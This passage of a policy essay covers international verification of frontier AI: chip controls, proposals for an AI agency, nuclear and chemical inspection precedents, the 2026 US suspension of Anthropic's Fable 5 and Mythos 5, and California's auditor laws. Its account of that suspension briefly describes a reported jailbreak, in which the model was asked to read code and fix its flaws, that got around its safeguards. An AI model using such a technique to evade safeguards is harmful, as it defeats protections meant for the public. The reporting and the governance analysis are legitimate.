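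The third stage could also include chips that slow down or stop without regular signed approval. This would make smuggled chips useless. It would also let whoever issued the approvals halt data centres in friendly countries.

### What members would receive

The fourth stage would make access to chips conditional on accepting oversight. Belfield calls this the Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that haven't met international safeguards. A state that regulated its frontier developers, tracked its chips and satisfied an international agency could import top-end chips in large quantities. A state that failed to do this would lose access until it complied. Members would also have some protection against "compute havens", countries that attract developers by promising not to regulate them.

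Belfield expects the chip agreement to cause resentment. The nuclear treaty allows some states to have nuclear weapons and forbids the rest, and big chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might see the chip agreement as similarly unequal. China might see it as another hostile act. Belfield's answer in 2024 was that existing controls simply cut China off from advanced chips, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. That contrast is weaker now that the January rule has given China a way to buy the H200, although Washington decides on each sale and can refuse any of them.

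Under Belfield's second proposal, the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies would form a public-private partnership to build a giant computing cluster and train frontier models there. He estimated that a leading training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could afford alone. If a pilot went well, other frontier projects would join, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership.

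Governments that joined would get access to the models and a share of the benefits. Belfield's closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that contributed more received more technology and earlier access. He considers unanimity, majority voting and votes weighted by funding, but concludes that the United States would more likely keep the final decision and only notify or consult its partners. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security.

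Unhappy allies could leave, and Belfield imagines them forming a rival project that combines Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. But he calls this very much a second-best option, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. The wartime atomic bomb project is a discouraging precedent for allies. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but had no part in the decisions, and the United States shut them out of the results after the war.

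Even partners without votes would make secrecy harder. A joint project would have to tell its members when a large training run was starting, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. It could share some of that information with China to reassure it. A president planning a surprise use of advanced AI would have trouble hiding it from half a dozen allied governments. Belfield ranks the partnership above both private companies and a purely American project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and they depend on allies having enough influence to restrain the US government.

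### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States used export controls on finished AI models in June 2026, and the episode is the best available evidence of how it might use such power.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order issued on 2 June 2026, told security agencies to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order said that nothing in the section on these measures authorised compulsory licensing, and that the order gave nobody any enforceable right against the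 government.

Officials had good reason to worry about hacking. Mythos, a family of models from Anthropic, had already found 23,019 security issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). The same ability could help an attacker. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use with safeguards against such misuse. Amazon's security team then reportedly warned the White House of a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Officials tried to have the release paused, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, and turned to export controls when that failed.

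On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

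Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable had found a few minor, already known weaknesses this way, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. The company agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts.

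The administration presented the ban as temporary. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return as soon as possible. In the last week of June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands. According to DW, his letter said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Users regained access on 1 July.

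Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the model while the government built its testing framework, the first time the government had made such a request before a release, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview on 26 June went to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each one (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI objected that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. It released the model broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

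### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, argued in August that the government has created a licensing system in all but name. In the group's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he says that no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He says other companies will treat a request as an order after seeing what happened to Anthropic. He adds that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

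The Foundation for American Innovation, which is not an opponent of the president, also called the supposedly voluntary programme an involuntary licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In July a White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases, according to CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But two unnamed sources in the same report said that the government was now choosing who could use the newest models.

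The White House has a point on the narrow legal question, since the executive order requires no licence. But the Commerce Department's letter did require one, under separate export-control powers that the order left intact. It is uncertain whether those powers cover access to Fable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law covers the release of technology to foreigners, whereas someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. Commerce could reply that thousands of Fable's answers are enough to train an imitation. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the department's position.

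By October the administration still hadn't published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, lists some of what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Speed and discretion

Supporters of American control can fairly point out that the government acted three days after Fable's release, when a treaty body would not yet have met. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, 19 days without two AI models would have been a minor loss by comparison, and the government did restore access.

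The features that made this possible also made it hard to tell whether the decision was right. The department didn't need a hearing, a published standard or a partner's agreement. The classified test that was supposed to identify dangerous models wasn't due until 1 August. Outsiders have Anthropic's account of the jailbreak but very little from the government to compare it with. Conner also notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which makes it harder to rule out a grudge. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes broad executive discretion, outside ordinary rulemaking, as this administration's usual way of governing, and the January chip rule fits that pattern.

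The episode was worse for allies than for Americans. The order treated British and Chinese users alike, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. The first customers to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes decisions about access moving quietly out of open politics. In India, Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats the American restrictions as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use and develop AI without depending on foreign permission. These are analysts' views, not official positions, but governments that share them have a reason to look for other suppliers. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned that American limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

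The government did not inspect any chips or data centres in June, so the episode provides little evidence about whether compute monitoring would work. It provides more evidence about judgement and sanction, because one government held both powers and used them without any formal role for its partners. Belfield's partnership would change this only slightly, because allies would be consulted but could be overruled.

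Conner proposes that Congress grant a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Washington could still act within days. But all of these safeguards operate through American institutions, so an ally that lost access would have to rely on Americans to object on its behalf.

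## The case for an international inspectorate

An ally that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 had to wait for the US government to reverse its decision. Under a deal between the United States and China, it would have to wait for both governments. An international inspectorate, meaning a permanent body with many member countries and its own staff, would let such states take part in verification. They have a claim to take part because they bear the risks. If someone used a frontier model to attack banks or design a disease, the harm would spread beyond the country that trained the model. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a UN meeting in July that an experiment was under way on societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

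The inspectorate's findings would also be credible to people who trust neither the US nor the Chinese government. In early 2003 the US government said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear sites around the world, found no sign of this and told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors were right, but their findings did not stop the United States, the agency's most powerful member, from invading. The findings did give every other government a reason to doubt the American claim, which American inspectors could not have done.

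An inspectorate might also suit the United States and China. China would probably rather admit a Brazilian or Swiss engineer to its data centres than an American one, and the United States presumably has the same reservation about Chinese engineers. A third party could also break deadlocks between the two countries, which Plan A leaves them to resolve by bargaining.

### What an AI agency would do

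Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same three tasks as the IAEA. The agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, check that developers follow them, and help members use the technology. The last task is partly meant to attract members. Inspections of data centres elsewhere offer little to a country with no frontier developer, so the agency would also provide training, computing infrastructure and joint projects.

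Belfield expects the agency to grow in five stages. National AI safety institutes first test new models, then share methods and results through their international network. Governments next turn those methods into common standards at AI summits. In the fourth stage, the agency starts to monitor compliance. It begins by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and later adds remote checks that show whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing. Inspectors enter data centres only in the fifth stage. They would visit just the largest ones, and might do no more than open some racks at random to see whether anyone had tampered with the devices that monitor the developer.

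Creating an international inspectorate could take a long time. The IAEA began work in 1957 but had no model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s. Leaving China out, as Belfield expects, would make the agency easier to set up, but it would defeat much of the purpose of an international body, because the Chinese government would have little reason to trust its findings.

He answers three objections to copying the IAEA. Critics say that governments agreed on how dangerous nuclear weapons were but don't agree about AI, and he replies that testing will supply the evidence. They also say that software is intangible, and he replies that training it takes enormous amounts of hardware and electricity. Finally, he rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, because most assessments credit the agency with building agreement on standards and catching violations.

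Robert Trager and colleagues designed a less intrusive alternative in 2023, which Belfield also discusses. Their International AI Organisation would certify countries, much as the UN's civil aviation body audits national aviation authorities. Foreign inspectors would examine a government's rules and how well it enforced them, and would mostly stay out of the data centres. This makes the organisation easier to accept, but it relies on the national regulator's honesty, which a rival would doubt.

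*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agency that can stop frontier training altogether. The paper calls its scheme a Compute Pause Button, and one of its eight authors works at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Chip factories would register with an international body and report what they make and who buys it. Inspectors would make unannounced visits and check those reports against factory logs, customs records and the buyers' own accounts. Governments would also set production quotas, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled medicines.

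The button would work through licences. Each chip would come licensed for a set number of calculations, and after using them up it would stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new licence. This would work even for a chip with no internet connection, because someone could deliver the licence on a physical device. The authority would pause AI development by refusing to renew licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues think engineers could have a basic version ready within a year, but they warn that a well-funded cheat might forge licences, and that a developer could disguise one huge training run as many small ones.

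The paper is much vaguer about who the authority would be. For licences it suggests a national regulator or a treaty body, and for export rules a Global AI Oversight Council under the G7, the OECD or the UN. The choice matters because China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so a council under either would be another version of allied control. The paper also doesn't settle who would have seats on the council or how it would vote, although whoever controlled the licences could stop the world's AI chips. The negotiators of nuclear and chemical treaties had to settle both questions.

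### Who sits on the nuclear agency's Board

The IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors decides whether a country has broken its commitments to the agency. Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board each year picks the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, "including the production of source materials", which mainly means uranium. If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. In practice, these two steps fill 13 seats. All the agency's members elect the other 22, region by region, for two-year terms.

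The founders needed the countries that had reactors and uranium, because without them the agency would have had nothing to inspect or share. Ranking countries by technology gave those countries near-permanent seats without naming them. It also rewarded uranium suppliers such as Australia, which has kept its seat since the 1950s despite having no nuclear power stations.

The ranking has always been partly political. The Statute, as published in East Germany's Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), reserved places for nine leading members, and the number rose to ten only after China joined in the 1980s. In 1977 the Board gave apartheid South Africa's seat to Egypt, which had a much smaller nuclear industry. VCDNP's *A Negotiating History of the Composition of the IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) also covers the "arealess" states, members that couldn't stand for election because no regional group had taken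 them in.

Countries outside the leading group have tried to change the rule, with little success. A proposal in the papers for the IAEA's 1997 General Conference would have abolished the globally advanced category and shared its seats among the regions. In 1999 the conference approved a larger Board of 43, but an amendment takes effect only once two-thirds of members accept it. A 2024 leaflet from the IAEA's lawyers still lists 1989 as the year of the last successful amendment. Countries that get privileged seats when an agency is founded will probably keep them for decades.

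That privilege doesn't include a veto. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides almost everything except the budget, according to the text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and Russia and China among the three against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The Board could outvote two great powers, but it couldn't control what other governments did with its finding.

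An AI agency with the same rule would certainly seat the United States and China. If chips replaced uranium as the source material, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would also have strong claims, as would Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN. The IAEA still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States, although Taiwan lost its IAEA membership in the early 1970s. An AI agency would need a similar arrangement from its first day, because most of the chips it tracked would come from Taiwan.

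### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Under Article III, every other member must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five have no such duty. Each has signed a voluntary agreement with the IAEA but decides which sites to offer, and the agency inspects only a few of them.

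West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets, while American competitors faced neither problem. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to inspectors, except those important to national security, so that the United States would not be asking other countries to accept inspections it refused itself. The treaty also gave countries without nuclear weapons something in return. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, though it sets no deadline and provides no inspectors.

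Al Ramiah and colleagues count 191 states that joined the bargain. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, refused an inspection, announced its withdrawal and built a bomb.

Separate rules for two classes of state would suit AI badly, even leaving aside the unfairness. Nuclear inspectors mainly make sure that countries without the bomb don't acquire it, so exempting countries that already have it leaves a big gap but doesn't defeat the purpose. In frontier AI, the countries that are already ahead carry out the activity that most needs checking, so a treaty that exempted them would leave the largest training runs uninspected.

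The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a better model in this respect because it has only one class of member. The United States and Russia had the largest stockpiles, and both had to declare and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last declared one in the world, in July 2023.

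Even this equality has limits. The 1998 US law implementing the convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from taking chemical samples out of the country. The convention contains neither exception. Congress could make similar exceptions when implementing an AI treaty, most obviously for data centres that run military work.

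### Who can send the inspectors

Most inspections need no vote because members have already agreed to routine visits. The IAEA carries out about 2,000 inspections a year, and the OPCW visits roughly 240 industrial sites in a normal year. The difficult question is what happens when one country suspects another of hiding something.

| Arrangement | Who may ask | What the governing council does | Use up to 2025 |
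|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The agency itself | Can demand urgent access if the state refuses | Twice: Romania in 1992, at its own request, and North Korea in 1993, which refused |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member | Can stop it within 12 hours, with 31 of 41 votes | Never |
| Nuclear test-ban inspection | Any member | Must approve it within 96 hours, with 30 of 51 votes | Never, because the treaty is not in force |

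Abstentions have opposite effects under the chemical and test-ban rules. Under Article IX of the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 members, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, so 11 abstentions are enough to let it proceed. Under Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 22 abstentions are enough to block an inspection. A powerful country could more easily persuade 22 governments to abstain than 31 to vote openly against an inspection.

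A member could use the chemical rule to harass or spy on a competitor. The convention therefore lets the inspected country cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, and the council may make a member that abuses the rule pay some of the costs. Under an AI treaty, the temptation to abuse inspections would probably be stronger and the secrets at stake more valuable.

Nobody knows how well these safeguards work, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. The right to request one may have deterred cheating, but it is at least as likely that governments didn't want to reveal their intelligence, invite a request in return, or look foolish if inspectors found nothing. Al Ramiah and colleagues count challenge inspections among the strengths of the chemical system and want the same right for data centres. Given this record, it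 would be unwise for an AI inspectorate to rely on members to accuse one another.

Inspections may also come too late. It can take five days after a country receives notice for inspectors to get inside a suspected chemical site, although they can watch the exits sooner. Chemicals tend to leave traces in soil and pipes, but a developer could stop a forbidden training run and delete its records in an afternoon. The developer could not remove 100,000 chips from a building in five days without somebody noticing, so a late inspection could still catch hidden hardware. It might well miss what the hardware had been used for, unless instruments had been recording all along.

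Routine visits can also miss activities that a country hasn't declared. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and confirmed that the declared material was there. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. Members responded in 1997 with a stronger type of agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask about undeclared activities and visit more places at short notice. Al Ramiah and colleagues credit the agency with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment plant in the early 2000s, but an Iranian exile group had made the site public in 2002, before inspectors went there. The agency then confirmed what the plant was and documented it to a standard that other governments accepted. An AI agency looking for hidden data centres would likewise need tips from defectors, journalists and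 national intelligence services, and governments would choose what intelligence to share.

### Giving every member the data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty dates from 1996 but has not taken effect. It still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 countries required, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Its monitoring network is operating anyway, with most of the 337 planned stations and laboratories now working. The network detects shocks in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles.

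The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which passes them on, raw and as lists of detected events, to every member that wants them, so a small country gets the same readings as the United States. When North Korea tested a bomb in February 2013, members had a first estimate of the time, place and strength in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test.

The treaty's protocol leaves it to each member, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Because all members share the instruments and data, none has to trust a single official's verdict. A country without seismologists will still rely on someone else's interpretation, but the centre reduces this disadvantage by training analysts and sending out processed results as well as raw signals.

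Control of the instruments is less secure because each station is on some country's territory. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, at least two Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data. Other members could see the outage, which was itself informative, but they couldn't turn the stations back on.

An AI version could distribute figures such as the number of chips at each site, the power they drew and the chip-days the developer declared. If the imaginary data centre left a million chip-days undeclared, every member would see the gap on the same day and could ask about it. Detailed training records would be harder to share because, unlike earthquake data, they may contain many trade secrets. The usefulness of shared data would therefore depend on confidential checking methods that are still being developed.

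### States without frontier labs

*AI needs trust*, a September 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that countries that host no frontier AI labs make better verifiers. An inspector whose country hosts such labs could go easy on them, or use a visit to a foreign competitor to learn its methods. Australia has no frontier labs to favour, and its own AI models are too far behind for stolen secrets to help much.

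Australia also has relevant experience. In 1996 India blocked the test-ban treaty in talks that required consensus, so Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring stations, the third most of any country. A government office in Canberra handles its nuclear and chemical verification duties, and a new AI Safety Institute works with foreign counterparts. The Lowy Institute wants these two bodies to plan a joint research programme. Australia's 160 data centres could serve as test sites, for example to study whether electricity use can reveal that a data centre is training a model. Early results suggest that electricity data can help.

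Practice inspections give the case some support. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another was dismantling a warhead. The inspectors must not learn the warhead's design, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others build nuclear weapons. In a 2009 exercise in Norway the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the owners of a mock bomb containing a harmless radioactive source, and British specialists played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors used seals, cameras and radiation detectors to track the mock bomb through its dismantlement. A second exercise took place in Britain in December 2010.

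The two governments concluded that countries without nuclear weapons could take a useful part. The exercises also exposed a limit of seals, which can show that the object leaving a building is the one that went in, but not that it was a genuine warhead. An inspector of AI development would have a similar difficulty if a developer handed over a complete and consistent record of the wrong training run.

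In 1978, only the United States and the Soviet Union had good reconnaissance satellites, so they alone could check most arms agreements, and other countries had to rely on what the superpowers chose to show them. To end this monopoly, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an international satellite monitoring agency to the UN General Assembly that year. A group of experts reported in 1981 that the agency was technically feasible and would cost well under 1% of the world's military spending. The agency could begin by interpreting pictures from members' satellites, then receive signals at its own ground stations, and finally launch its own satellites.

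Neither superpower supported the idea, and the agency never came into being. France eventually got round the monopoly by launching its own satellite, SPOT, in 1986 and selling the pictures to anyone who paid. A middle-sized country could build and fly a satellite without asking permission, but a country that wants readings from inside an American or Chinese data centre will need the owner's consent.

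### Alliances, skills and leverage

A country without frontier AI labs can still be partial. The Lowy Institute accepts that Beijing and Washington would be unlikely to trust Australia equally, because of its alliance with the United States, and suggests that Australia contribute to a multilateral body rather than act as a referee. Even that could be difficult, because China could reject Australian inspectors. Countries under IAEA inspection can refuse individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. Switzerland, Brazil or Singapore might be easier to accept, but each has important trade with both powers, and a government can favour a trading partner as easily as a domestic company.

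A country with no frontier developer would still have a motive to steal secrets, because it could pass them to an ally or use them to start a developer of its own. The Lowy Institute is right that Australia would gain less from stolen methods than China or the United States would. But the argument depends on the country staying out of frontier development, and many governments would like to enter it.

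An inspectorate would also have trouble finding skilled staff, because most people who understand frontier training work for the companies it would inspect. It could hire from those companies, but some recruits would hope to go back and might be reluctant to accuse a future employer. Its budget may also be small. Australia's AI Safety Institute, for example, has A$29.9 million for its first four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, and a year's funding would buy at most a few hundred leading AI chips.

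This problem looks more manageable than the others, because countries without a technology have learned to monitor it before. In 1976 Sweden, which has no nuclear weapons, persuaded the UN's disarmament negotiators to set up an international group of seismologists. Its members spent two decades working out how to exchange data and tell explosions from earthquakes, and the test-ban network grew out of their work. An AI inspector likewise doesn't need to know how to build a frontier model to count chips, read a power meter or notice that two records don't match. Judging whether an experiment is dangerous takes more expertise, so for years the inspectorate would probably depend on people from the industry to do it.

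The hardest problem for an inspectorate would be getting countries to comply. When the IAEA finds a serious breach, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, the two countries an AI inspectorate would most need to check, both have vetoes there. The IAEA can also withdraw its technical help, but neither country needs help with AI. The most effective sanction would be to cut off new chips, which only the few countries in the chip supply chain, chiefly the United States, could do.

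An inspectorate could therefore have access, instruments and data, and make much of the judgement, without being able to impose sanctions itself. Powerful members can also put pressure on its staff. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, and members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he didn't get his job back. Fixed budgets and terms of office would help protect the head of an AI agency, if the largest contributors kept paying.

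### The Bridgetown and Paris calls

Many governments now want some international role in AI safety. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In the same week, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign the call. A few days earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses wouldn't solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

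On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that can't manage this alone. He asked governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

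Independent oversight could mean an agency with a right to enter data centres, or a panel that reads what companies send. Guterres does not propose such an agency in any of these reports. He was more definite about representation, saying that only the UN had the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. Of the countries at the July dialogue, 111 had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted small states to be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, as a condition of buying them. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give countries without large data centres a basic amount of compute.

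The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has a narrower membership and more detailed promises. Its signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the findings that aren't sensitive, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the text on the Dutch government's website. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will also share warnings about serious incidents and explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration gives no one the right to inspect, and it doesn't mention chips or data centres.

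The number of signatories varies by date and list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it*, counted six countries and ten companies on 10 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including the additions of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies. The Canadian prime minister's office said the declaration remained open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron was citing 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and arguing that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a market.

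The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, as Stanciuc reported, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did sign, together accounted for about 48% of the compute that the five leading developers used in December 2025. But they rent nearly all of it, and an inspectorate based on the early lists of signatories would have the agreement of only one of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, Microsoft.

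Guterres leaves office at the end of December, about eleven months before his deadline. His successor will have to persuade the United States and China to join the framework, or other countries to build it without them.

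## The case for independent organisations as verifiers

A UN framework is at least a year away, and an inspectorate with its own staff would take longer, but outside specialists are already working inside the companies. In February and March 2026, four of the five largest frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR assess the AI agents they use internally, though no treaty or statute required them to. METR is an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how risky they are. Each company let it use the company's most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

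Verifiers outside both government and industry have the advantages of skill and speed. An international inspectorate would have to borrow people from AI companies to judge whether an experiment is dangerous. Staff at METR, an independent organisation, do this sort of work all the time, and they can change their tests as soon as a new model makes the old ones useless.

There can also be several such organisations. If one misses a danger or is too lenient with a developer, another can publish a different finding, whereas a mistake by a single inspectorate might stand for years. These verifiers would be fairly weak, since they could only examine and publish, but they would also be hard to abuse because none could halt a data centre or cut off a country's chips.

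These organisations have mostly checked models and safety arguments so far, but they could probably check compute too. Even where a developer rents its chips, an assessor inside the company could compare the records of which jobs ran on which chips with what the developer had declared, without visiting the owners' data centres. The assessor would still be unlikely to find a data centre that the developer had kept out of those records.

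Independent verifiers also do little to build trust between governments. China has no obvious reason to believe an American nonprofit's report on an American company, so it would want Chinese or neutral organisations to have the same access.

### California's laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026 that start to define who counts as a verifier. Both give the work to the state's Government Operations Agency.

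SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the designation criteria, the application requirements and the procedures for suspending a verifier, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets no date for designating the first verifier. While it writes the criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

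A verifier may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. In setting its criteria, the agency must also consider whether a verifier depends on the company for its operations or management, and whether the company could influence the verifier's conclusions. Each verifier will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding. The law doesn't require that report to include the verifier's findings about any model.

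AB 1405 applies more widely, to anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with California law. The agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules on independence. An auditor may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, although a reasonable fee doesn't count as one. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

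Legislators relaxed one of these rules before passing the law. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The office of Senator McNerney, who authored SB 813, describes that law as a voluntary framework. A registered auditor gives its report to the company it audited and has no duty to publish it. The report must mention any important gaps in the auditor's access, but the auditor has no right to demand the missing access. Neither law mentions chips or data centres.

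Anthropic supported both SB 813 and AB 1405. In its letter on SB 813, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic said that outside experts who "check the homework" of AI developers are critical for safety. Encode, an advocacy group, and Fathom, the bill's sponsor, also supported the final version. Supporters of AB 1405 included Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy and the Omidyar Network.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that AI auditing is too immature for a state scheme, and that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice because courts may consider them. SB 813 does make an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups also opposed AB 1405. SB 813 passed its final votes by 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. The Senate vote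 on AB 1405 was closer, at 29 to 10.

An early version of SB 813 let developers use a model's certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the final law dropped the presumption too. Losing this legal protection probably makes certificates less attractive to developers, but it also removes a strong incentive to look for a lenient certifier.

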